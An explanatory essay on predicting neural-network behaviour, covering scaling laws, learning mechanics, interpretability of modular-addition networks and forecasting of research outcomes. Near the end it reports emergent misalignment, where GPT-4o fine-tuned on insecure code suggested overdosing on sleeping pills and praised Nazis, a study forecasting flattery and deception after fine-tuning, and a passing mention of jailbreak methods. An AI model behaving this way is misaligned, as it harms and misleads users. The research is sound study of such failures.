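People who use a language model care about what it can do, and the loss measures only how well it predicts text. *Downstream scaling laws* try to predict scores on particular tasks from the pretraining loss. In the most convenient case,

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from small networks and then use for large ones.

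Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. In the other 28, the score got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to follow a curve or showed no trend. Some of these tasks may still follow a regular pattern, such as a score that stays near chance and then climbs along an S-shaped curve, but it is hard to predict from small networks where the climb will begin.

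The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. To compare networks trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text. Networks trained on RedPajama looked better on a test of answering questions in conversation than networks trained on C4 when researchers measured the loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A developer choosing training data could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same networks.

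Lourie and colleagues also compared two projects that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. On a test of common-sense questions, one project's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean law. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend because its networks covered too narrow a range of losses.

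*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. If the pretraining data stay the same, networks with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. This is compatible with the figure of 39%, because two networks with equal losses can have equal scores even if the curve relating loss to score bends suddenly. A developer who has seen only one side of the bend still can't predict the other.

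A developer can reliably forecast the loss of a much larger network from its training budget, but often cannot tell from that loss which tasks the network will do well.

### Benchmarks that vary together

Scores on different tasks are also related. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared public language models on a set of standard benchmarks and found that three dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first dimension, by far the largest, was general, in that models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

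Epoch AI, a research institute, reported something similar in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). It found a general dimension and a weaker second one that separated Anthropic's Claude models from others, because the Claude models were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and mathematics.

With one dimension, estimating a missing score takes two steps. Suppose that each model has a single ability and each benchmark a single difficulty, and that

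score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model that scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 must have an ability of about 1, so it should score about 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 2, even if nobody has tested it on that benchmark. The calculation doesn't use the model's weights, architecture or training. It works for the same reason as the prediction about sweating and electric shocks in Cronbach and Meehl's network, where a common trait linked several measures.

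This passes Valentine's test of recovering a forgotten value, at least approximately, and assumes nothing about the models' internals. But the pattern also depends on which models developers have chosen to build. If a developer trained the model heavily on questions like those in the second benchmark, its score there might rise to 60% while its score on the first stayed at 73%. The estimate would fail because the pattern comes from comparing models, and nobody had established that it would hold after an intervention on one of them.

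### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they call it *learning mechanics*. It would describe how training moves a network through the space of possible weights, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. They group the evidence into five bodies of work, each with large gaps that they acknowledge:

| Body of work | Example | What is missing |
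|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that people can solve exactly | Networks without activation functions learn the strongest patterns first | A general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning |
| Limits of infinite size | Very wide networks either keep their initial features or learn new ones, depending on how they are scaled | Proof that real networks approximate these limits |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws and the edge of stability | A way to predict the exponents, and a reason why sharpness rises in realistic networks |
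| Theories of *hyperparameters*, the settings developers choose | The best learning rate for a narrow network can carry over to a wide one | A full account of why this works at practical sizes |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Image generators with different architectures make nearly identical pictures from the same random noise | An agreed measure of how similar two networks are inside |

One law in their survey can recover facts that behaviour conceals. No test of behaviour can reveal the weights w₁, w₂ and v of the small two-layer network described earlier. But gradient descent changes v in proportion to w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and w₁ and w₂ in proportion to vx₁ and vx₂. When the steps are very small, v² and w₁² + w₂² therefore change by the same amount, and their difference,

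v² − w₁² − w₂²

keeps its starting value throughout training.

Suppose v starts at 1 and the other weights at 0, so the difference is always 1. If the network learns from one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 5, then w₂ is always twice w₁. Training can reach only one set of weights that gives the right answer, with v about 1.67, w₁ about 0.60 and w₂ about 1.20. Someone who knew the starting weights and the example could calculate these values without inspecting the trained network. Similar laws hold in some large networks, although random batches and larger steps make them slightly inexact.

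The solvable networks also explain why learning often happens in stages. Take a network with two weights in a row, v and w, whose product u must grow to match the strength s of the pattern it is learning. If v and w start equal and the steps are very small, u grows at the rate 2u(s − u), which is slow at first because u is small. Starting from 0.001, u takes about 1.04 units of time to get halfway to a strength of 4, but 3.45 to get halfway to a strength of 1. Two such networks trained side by side, one on each pattern, would learn the stronger pattern almost completely before making noticeable progress on the weaker one.

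The work on hyperparameters has had the clearest practical use. Under the usual scheme for setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so developers have to search for it again at each width. Researchers worked out how to scale the learning rate and the starting weights with width so that even an infinitely wide network would keep learning new features. Under the resulting scheme, μP, the best base learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows. Developers can therefore tune a narrow network, which costs less to train, and use the same settings for a wide one.

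Other results relate the learning rate to the batch size, the number of examples in each batch. In ordinary gradient descent on random batches, doubling both and halving the number of steps often leaves the path of the weights almost the same. For algorithms that adapt the step size for each weight, the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size, so it should double when the batch size quadruples.

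These results share more quantities than the entries in *Evidence Sets* do, but they fall into two clusters. The laws about sharpness, learning rate and momentum depend closely on one another, as do the laws about loss, size and data. There are few links between the two clusters. For example, when researchers revised Kaplan's exponent from 0.73 to about 0.5, nobody had to reconsider the stability limit. Porian's results imply that the clusters are connected, because tuning the training algorithm changed the exponent, but no equation yet predicts by how much. Simon and colleagues list the relation between curvature, features and generalisation among ten open problems that they expect the theory to solve within a decade.

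Many theorists believe that a practical network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, as a weather forecast on a coarse grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. This hypothesis could unify much more. If it is right, making a network larger helps mainly by reducing the approximation error. It would be wrong if a finite network had some general advantage that couldn't be achieved in any other way.

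Sceptics observe that decades of work haven't produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that sciences usually take decades to mature. Some sceptics also object that language models are too complicated, and Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories such as μP can still be useful. Others think the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues want both, since what a network learns depends on structure in the data as well as on the training process.

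They also accept that a theory of weights may be at the wrong level to answer questions about a model's goals or personality. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of computations inside trained networks to biology, and the study of overall behaviour to psychology. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies that someone who knew all the laws of training might still have no idea what a particular model had learned to do.

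### What the critics dispute

*Quick Paper Review*, an online response to Simon and colleagues, argues that they make a stronger case that some theory is emerging than that it is broad or useful. The reviewer remains unconvinced on all these points and thinks learning mechanics has mostly explained results that experimenters already had. The main exception is the work on hyperparameters, but the reviewer says people can derive those rules by experiment or from simple toy models. Engineers who work on large language models told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind hadn't helped them.

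That is informal testimony, and a rule can be valuable even if there was another way to find it. But the complaint about contact with current language models has support elsewhere. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that most predictions in deep learning hold only in settings close to those where researchers first found them. He contrasts this with gravity, which works the same way on the Earth's surface as in the Moon's orbit. He makes exceptions for scaling laws and for the theories of very wide networks that led to μP.

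A commenter on the review suggested that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about language models, most of the complexity may be in the data. The reviewer replied that the failure of one kind of theory is no evidence that another will succeed, and that generalisation must also depend on the learning system, because a rock doesn't learn from any amount of data. Neither has a working theory of data, so they mostly disagree about where to look for an explanation.

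Learning mechanics also deals mainly with averages. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, which is sensible for forecasting loss. But a disastrous answer to one question in a million would hardly change a network's average loss. The reviewer adds that the theory has no prospect of identifying the algorithm inside any particular network, so it couldn't be used to audit one.

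Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, criticise the habit of explaining surprising findings one at a time. They argue that double descent, grokking and *lottery tickets* don't matter much in practice. Ordinary precautions against overfitting usually remove double descent, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale. Grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic tasks. Lottery tickets are small parts of an untrained network that could learn as well as the whole network if trained by themselves, but researchers can identify them reliably only by training the full network first, which is the step they were supposed to make unnecessary.

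Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an explanation to show how easy it is to produce one. They rounded the weights of some networks, counted how many were prime numbers, and found that the count tracked test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking. One could make up a story about hidden arithmetic in the data to explain this. The theory makes a true claim about the inside of the network, but they expect that a developer who tried to control the number of primes would gain nothing.

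Jeffares and van der Schaar want explanations that teach general principles. Neither the count of primes nor a complete list of a network's calculations does this. Double descent was useful in this way because it made researchers reconsider the belief that a model must get worse once it is large enough to overfit.

The edge of stability meets their standard better than the three puzzles do. Researchers observed it at every reasonable learning rate when they trained standard networks with full-batch gradient descent on a common image dataset, and the explanation led to predictions for other algorithms. Their standard is less suitable for safety, though, because an effect that seldom appears in ordinary training may still matter if it is dangerous.

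Part of their advice to researchers is close to the 2021 proposal. They recommend sharing code so that others can reproduce each phenomenon, and cataloguing each phenomenon with the data, architectures and training methods that produce it. *Evidence Sets* mostly left out those details.

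## What looking inside trained networks adds

The laws of training and scaling don't describe what a particular network has learned to do. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The work is slow, so its value depends partly on how long the results stay useful.

### Gears as an investment

Wentworth compares a gears-level model to a capital investment because it takes a lot of work to build but then helps each time someone uses it. His example is a maze. Most people solve a maze by trying a path, continuing while it seems to lead towards the exit and turning back at dead ends. This works on almost any maze, but they have to search again if the start and exit change. Someone could instead look for a chain of walls that crosses the maze with only one opening. The shortest route between any two points then either stays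 on one side of the chain or goes through the opening.

Suppose a search takes ten minutes, finding the chain takes an hour, and knowing the chain halves the time of every later search. The time saved equals that hour after twelve searches, but someone who needs only one search would waste most of the hour. Wentworth therefore thinks a company with six months' money left should use black-box methods, while a thousand-year-old vampire should care only about gears.

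Manioc, a root that can contain cyanide, shows both sides of the argument. Traditional ways of preparing it remove the poison, although the cooks who developed them didn't know it was there. Scientists discovered the mechanism only after many people who had abandoned the tradition fell ill. But now that they know about the cyanide, they can test a new recipe before anyone eats it, or breed plants that contain less of the poison.

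One reader objected that there is often no real choice between the two approaches, since nobody would design a calculator by connecting transistors at random. Wentworth replied that engineers do use black-box optimisers on arithmetic circuits, often starting from a design they understand. Another reader thought black-box methods could be investments too. Wentworth agreed that learning how to compare two versions of an advertisement is an investment, but said the result of any one comparison isn't, because it soon goes out of date.

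Developers replace their networks often, so an account of one network's gears could also go out of date quickly. It will last longer if other networks have the same gears. The *universality* hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar mechanisms.

### A network that adds on a circle

One of the most thorough accounts of a trained network concerns modular addition, the clock-like arithmetic used in the grokking experiments. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113 and then worked out how it did so. The network was a *transformer*, the type behind current language models. In a transformer, *attention heads* move information between positions in the input, and ordinary neurons process the result. This network scored each of the 113 possible answers and chose the one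 with the highest score.

It represented numbers as points on circles and added their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, explain the method with the fact that a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. On a 12-hour clock face, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each number becomes an angle, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are 0.5 and −0.866 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3.
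2. The network combines these using two identities from trigonometry, in which A and B are the angles:
   cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B
   sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B
   The results are 0.866 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°.
3. Each possible answer has an angle C, and its score is cos(A + B − C). This is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for 2 o'clock and −1 for 7 o'clock.

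The trained network used five circles of 113 points. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on one circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. If all five count equally, the score for a possible answer c is the sum, over these five values of k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

For 60 + 70 modulo 113, the correct answer is 17. Each of the five circles adds 1 to its score, for a total of 5. The circle with steps of 14 is nearly useless by itself, because it gives 0.998 to the wrong answers 9 and 25. Both are 8 away from 17, and 8 steps of 14 make 112 places, almost a full turn. But over all five circles, these two answers score only 1.40 each.

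A formula of this kind, with a separate weight for each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested this explanation by altering the computation. Deleting any one circle's contribution to the scores made the network much worse, while deleting everything except the five circles reduced its loss by 70%. When they blocked the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability.

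This is a gears-level model by both Valentine's tests and Wentworth's criterion. It makes claims about the network's internals that anyone with the weights can check. And someone who forgot where the network placed the number 60 could work it out from the positions of 59 and 61.

### A sudden change that was gradual inside

The network grokked, fitting its training data (about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums) early on but reaching nearly perfect accuracy on the rest only after about 10,000 steps. Once Nanda and colleagues knew about the circles, they could look for them throughout the run. They measured the loss with only the five circles left in the scores (the *restricted loss*), and the loss on the training data with the five circles removed (the *excluded loss*). Removing the circles should barely affect a network that has memorised its training data, but should make one that adds angles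 fail.

| Phase | Steps | Loss on other sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circles had therefore been developing for thousands of steps before the test results improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Adding angles requires smaller weights than memorising sums, so weight decay first favours the circles and later removes the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty didn't grok.

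The measurements inside the network showed steady progress, which is evidence against the earlier suggestion that training is a more or less random search for the solution that generalises.

But Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles to track only because they had already analysed the finished network. They acknowledge that they can't predict when the sudden improvement will come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses another gap by giving a mathematical account of why training produces circles in a simpler two-layer network.

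### Different algorithms for the same sums

Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some of them used a different algorithm. They called the algorithm that adds angles the Clock and the other one the Pizza.

The Pizza also begins with points on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the correct answer, 1 o'clock. 5 and 8 also add up to 1 o'clock, but their halfway point is in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs with the same sum have halfway points on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. These lines divide the circle into slices, which explains the name.

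When two numbers are directly opposite each other on the clock, their midpoint doesn't determine their sum. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but some are close. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

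Zhong and colleagues' main example of a Pizza was a network whose attention stayed the same for every input. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They found sharp transitions between the two types as they varied the networks' width and how strongly attention depended on the input.

A Clock and a Pizza both add correctly, but they can be distinguished by their scores, because a Pizza scores the correct answer lower when the two inputs are nearly opposite. Part of the difference between the networks is therefore visible without looking inside them.

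Two papers from 2025 dispute how different the algorithms are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both are versions of one more general method resembling the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

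Each division leaves a group of possible numbers, and only one number is in both groups. Similarly, a single circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that it can't easily separate, such as 9, 17 and 25 on the circle with steps of 14, and the circles together leave one answer. If this is right, squaring the modulus should only about double the number of circles a network needs. McCracken and colleagues found this slow growth in Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks. They accept that the details can differ between networks, just as two programs can use the same search method but store their lists differently.

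In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim that the two types don't differ even in these details. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza trained by Zhong and colleagues, then examined groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had regarded as a mark of the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

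The two papers share most of their authors, so they don't independently support each other. They also disagree with part of the original account by Nanda and colleagues, who had described neurons with formulas that multiply waves from the two inputs. McCracken and colleagues found that adding the waves was enough for the first layer. So even for a very small network whose weights anyone can download, researchers revised the explanation two years later.

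Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. The general method is enough to explain why both add correctly and why more circles help. To work out which sums a network has the lowest confidence on, we also need to know how it combines the two numbers. If universality holds for general methods but not for details, what we learn from one network will only partly apply to the next.

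### Many explanations that pass the tests

Stricter testing may not settle such disputes, because incompatible explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check almost every possible explanation.

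There is more than one way to compute exclusive or from simpler steps. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same final answer, but their intermediate steps are different.

Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when they remove everything else. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 valid interpretations of its neurons as logical steps.

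The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its steps. Suppose a network uses the algorithm "A or B, but not both", and one neuron seems to represent "both inputs are on". When both inputs are on, the network answers no. The researcher then replaces that neuron's activation with the one it has when both inputs are off. In the algorithm, "A or B" is still true but "both" is now false, so the network's answer should change to yes. This is an *interchange intervention*. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Together, the two could be matched to the network's neurons in 159 ways.

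Larger networks had more interpretations. When the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of interpretations found by the search that began with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer, but the average never fell to one.

More data wouldn't help here, since the researchers already had every weight and could run every input. The problem lies partly in the tests, because a circuit that can do a task by itself isn't necessarily what the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should also have to justify leaving the rest of the network out of an explanation.

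*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a more serious problem with interchange interventions. Researchers must choose a rule that translates the network's activations into the steps of the algorithm. With flexible enough rules, these tests reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. That accuracy must have come from the translation rule, so a high score is informative only if there are limits on which rules are allowed.

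*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the theory behind these tests is too strict in another way, because it treats an explanation as either right or wrong, although explanations can be partly right or more or less complete.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it helps people predict and control a network. This is reasonable for a developer who knows in advance which changes she will make. But two explanations can give the same predictions for every intervention tried so far and different predictions for the next one, as the series and parallel boxes did when an element came loose.

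The networks in these experiments were also tiny, and large language models may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who believes this should show why the problem would disappear. When they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros and ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

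Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty, since they can't check their explanations against a known design of the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the field's methods on an old computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. They were responding to a popular belief among neuroscientists that the field mainly lacks data. Because they simulated the chip, they could record as much data as they wanted and perform any experiment.

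"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip, treating three video games as its behaviours. Each transistor performs a basic operation that the games depend on to different degrees, so removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. That result could be mistaken for evidence that those transistors were specialised for that game. The methods found real patterns in the recordings but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

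This is a warning about experiments that remove parts of a network. They can show that a behaviour depends on a part, as when deleting a circle made the addition worse, but not what the part does. Nanda and colleagues had stronger evidence because they could also compare a formula for the whole calculation with the activations at each stage. The chip is an imperfect comparison, though, because it was designed, unlike the circuits in a trained network.

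### A sound method with a doubtful explanation

An explanation of a network's internals can also be wrong even when the regularity it was meant to explain still holds. *Batch normalisation* is a popular way to make training faster and more reliable. It takes each neuron's values over the current batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If a neuron produces 2, 4 and 6 for three examples, the normalised values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If training later changes the original values to 12, 14 and 16, the normalised values stay the same.

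*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) recounts Ioffe and Szegedy's 2015 explanation of the benefit. During training, every layer's inputs keep changing because the layers before it are changing. Ioffe and Szegedy called this *internal covariate shift* and argued that normalisation helps by reducing it. The example makes this plausible, since the next layer would receive the same inputs after the jump from 2, 4 and 6 to 12, 14 and 16 as before it. Their explanation became the most widely accepted one.

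In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps by reducing shifts in the inputs to later layers. In one experiment they added constantly changing noise after the normalisation step, which made those inputs shift a lot. The networks still trained about as well as with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than without it. The researchers found no link between the benefit and reduced shift, and in one sense batch normalisation might not reduce the shift at all.

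*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss landscape smoother. The slope at one point is then a better guide to the slope a short distance away, so gradient descent can safely take larger steps. Several other ways of normalising activations had a similar effect.

Developers who used batch normalisation as a rule of thumb lost nothing when the explanation that it reduces internal covariate shift failed. In this case, the observation that it helps training was more reliable than the proposed mechanism. But a developer who believed the explanation might have spent months on other ways to reduce the shift. Still, experimenters could find out that the explanation was probably wrong because it made a claim about the network's internals.

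### Testing narrower claims in larger models

Researchers don't need a complete explanation to learn something definite about a network's internals. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many experiments it takes to establish a particular claim, such as that two attention heads are enough to carry an answer. If α is the acceptable chance of wrongly asserting the claim, the average number of interventions is at least

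ln(1/α) ÷ D

D is the average information each intervention provides for distinguishing the actual network from the most similar one in which the claim is false. If D is 0.01 and the acceptable chance of error is 5%, the researcher needs about 300 interventions. If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough. D is zero, for example, when someone tests only intact boxes to find out whether they contain a series or a parallel circuit.

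For claims about attention heads, D depends on the margin by which the best set of heads passes the chosen threshold. Halving that margin roughly quadruples D.

He and colleagues applied this to seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. Before running the experiments, they registered 223 claims about circuits and the number of interventions they expected each to need. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and 89% were within the expected number of interventions. Two of the models recalled facts with perfect accuracy, but one needed two heads to do so and the other needed three.

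They also compared six smaller language models with the same architecture on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". All six were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the other five, which differed only in their random starting point, needed two. With a stricter threshold, some of those five also needed three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed about the same.

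This approach avoids part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because a claim that *some* pair of heads is sufficient can be true even if several pairs are. But the claim is much weaker than the account of modular addition, because it identifies which heads can carry the answer without describing how they compute it. The comparison between the small models also suggests that a detailed map of one network's circuits may not apply even to a second network trained the same way.

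### What interpretability should aim for

In 2025 researchers disagreed about how much of a large network to try to explain. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wanted developers to be able to check an AI system for dangerous tendencies much as doctors scan a brain. He thought interpretability could make this possible but might not do so before AI systems became extremely powerful, and he called for much more work on it.

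Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the writer Laura Hiscott argued that years of research into the small mechanisms inside networks had produced few practical results, and that large networks may be too complex for people to understand this way. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to something recognisable, such as honesty. Because these patterns are still internal to the network, their proposal is closer to a coarser gears-level model than to a pure black box.

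Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, later took a middle position with his colleagues at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 they said they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They preferred to work on problems where they could measure progress, and to use the simplest method that worked, whether or not it involved looking inside the network.

Others continued to defend the more ambitious goal. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, trained language models in which most of the weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the circuits easier to trace. The approach is to train a network that people can explain, rather than to explain whatever network training produces. But such networks need more compute to reach a given level of capability, so the most capable models aren't built this way.

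Wentworth's argument doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides expect different benefits from building a gears-level model. Analysing one small network took a great deal of manual work, and the evidence from repeated training runs suggests that researchers would have to find much of the detail again for the next network. That favours Hendrycks and Hiscott, or the pragmatic approach. If researchers could automate the search for circuits, however, they could repeat it for every new network, and it would matter much less how long any one map of the circuits stayed accurate.

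## Predicting new experiments and rare failures

Developers rarely have a detailed account of the circuits in the networks they train, so they base most decisions on intuitions formed in earlier experiments. If those intuitions are good, they should be able to predict the results of experiments they haven't seen.

### Experts against a fine-tuned language model

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of competing methods, such as two ways of tricking a language model into ignoring its safety training. Each pair came from a single conference paper that compared the methods on at least three benchmarks. The task was to predict from their descriptions which method won on more benchmarks.

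Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics. On 45 pairs, the experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Counting only the expert who turned out to be the best on each topic raised this to 60%.

The experts seem to have had few intuitions in common about these pairs. They agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but if each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

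Ordinary language models did about as badly as the experts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 52%, even after looking up related papers. The scoring was stricter for models, which had to answer each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and inconsistent answers counted as a mistake. Guessing at random each time would score only 25%, so 52% may reflect some ability to predict results.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. Its score rose to 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs. It got 29 of the 45 pairs that the experts had judged right (64.4%), so its true accuracy on pairs like these could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%. The result on the full set is much more precise, but the experts didn't attempt that set.

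The improvement came from training on outcomes alone. When the researchers instead fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on reasoning it had written for its own correct predictions, it scored only 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was poor. Still, the network learned something from 6,000 results that it couldn't already put into words, and a written evidence set depends on putting experience into words. Details also mattered in a trial on 600 pairs before any fine-tuning, where summaries of whole papers raised the score from 42% to 53% and abstracts lowered it to 39%. A list of findings that leaves out the experimental conditions may have the same weakness as the abstracts.

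A language model could also do well by remembering published results. To prevent this, the researchers made sure that at least one method in every test pair had appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and let the system look up only older papers. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods, which made little difference to the predictions.

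The best safeguard was a set of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

It can be hard to tell whether a language model's answer comes from memory or inference. In the blog post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, several models named most of the people who wrote the paper *Conditional Misalignment*. But the names they got right belonged to the team behind an earlier, well-known paper, and they missed an author who was new, so they had probably guessed from the subject.

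*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small models fine-tuned on past outcomes can match or beat much larger ones at choosing the better idea. The evidence so far covers only language processing, and it doesn't show how much such forecasts would help researchers decide what to try.

### A result that few people expected

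Choosing between two known methods is a different skill from anticipating an effect that nobody has looked for. In *emergent misalignment*, training a network to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, told Filan (2025) in an interview that the original experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary help with a program and receives code with security holes and no warning.

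The network then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes suggested taking a large number of sleeping pills when a user said they were bored, and sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. It gave such answers about 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on a selected set. Training on secure code had almost no such effect.

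The team found this by accident. They were testing whether networks can describe their own habits, and noticed that the one trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned. One of them, Jan Betley, then tried the open-ended questions out of curiosity.

In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (Qureshi, 2026), Evans recalled that the team asked some people to predict emergent misalignment before telling them about it, and that they didn't expect it. He described the survey as small and gave no figures, but he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. Asking beforehand was sensible because surprising results often seem obvious later. One commenter on an online forum has since said that emergent misalignment is the kind of thing they would have predicted years ago, because they expected training to generalise in all sorts of crazy ways,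 but that expectation would have fitted almost any strange result equally well.

Wen and colleagues chose a difficult set of comparisons for the experts, and Evans's team asked about a result because it was surprising, so the two studies don't show that practitioners' experience is worthless. Neither covered routine predictions, such as whether training will diverge at a hundred times the usual learning rate. Researchers seldom publish results that everyone in the field could have predicted, so tests based on published findings will tend to make experience look less useful than it is.

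### Forecasting misalignment from training data

Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they could collect many cases and look for patterns. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 language models on various datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. They then asked forecasters to predict whether a given dataset would make a given model significantly worse on one of these measures. The test used datasets and models that the forecasting system hadn't seen, and the models were the five most capable.

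They scored forecasters by *AUROC*, the probability that a forecaster rates a random case in which the failure emerged as riskier than a random case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best language models available scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. A system that combined four numbers scored 0.80:

- how often this kind of failure had emerged in earlier runs
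- how coherently the new data push a network towards it
- how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the network already failed in this way before fine-tuning

An AI system estimated the second and third numbers from the data, and a simple statistical formula fitted to earlier runs combined all four. This is close to a working evidence set, because it uses past results to make forecasts about new networks without examining their weights. But the formula relied mainly on how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour, and the researchers included that number because they hypothesised that narrow training makes the network's whole persona more malicious. As with inflation and expectations, an idea about the system's internal workings suggested what to measure.

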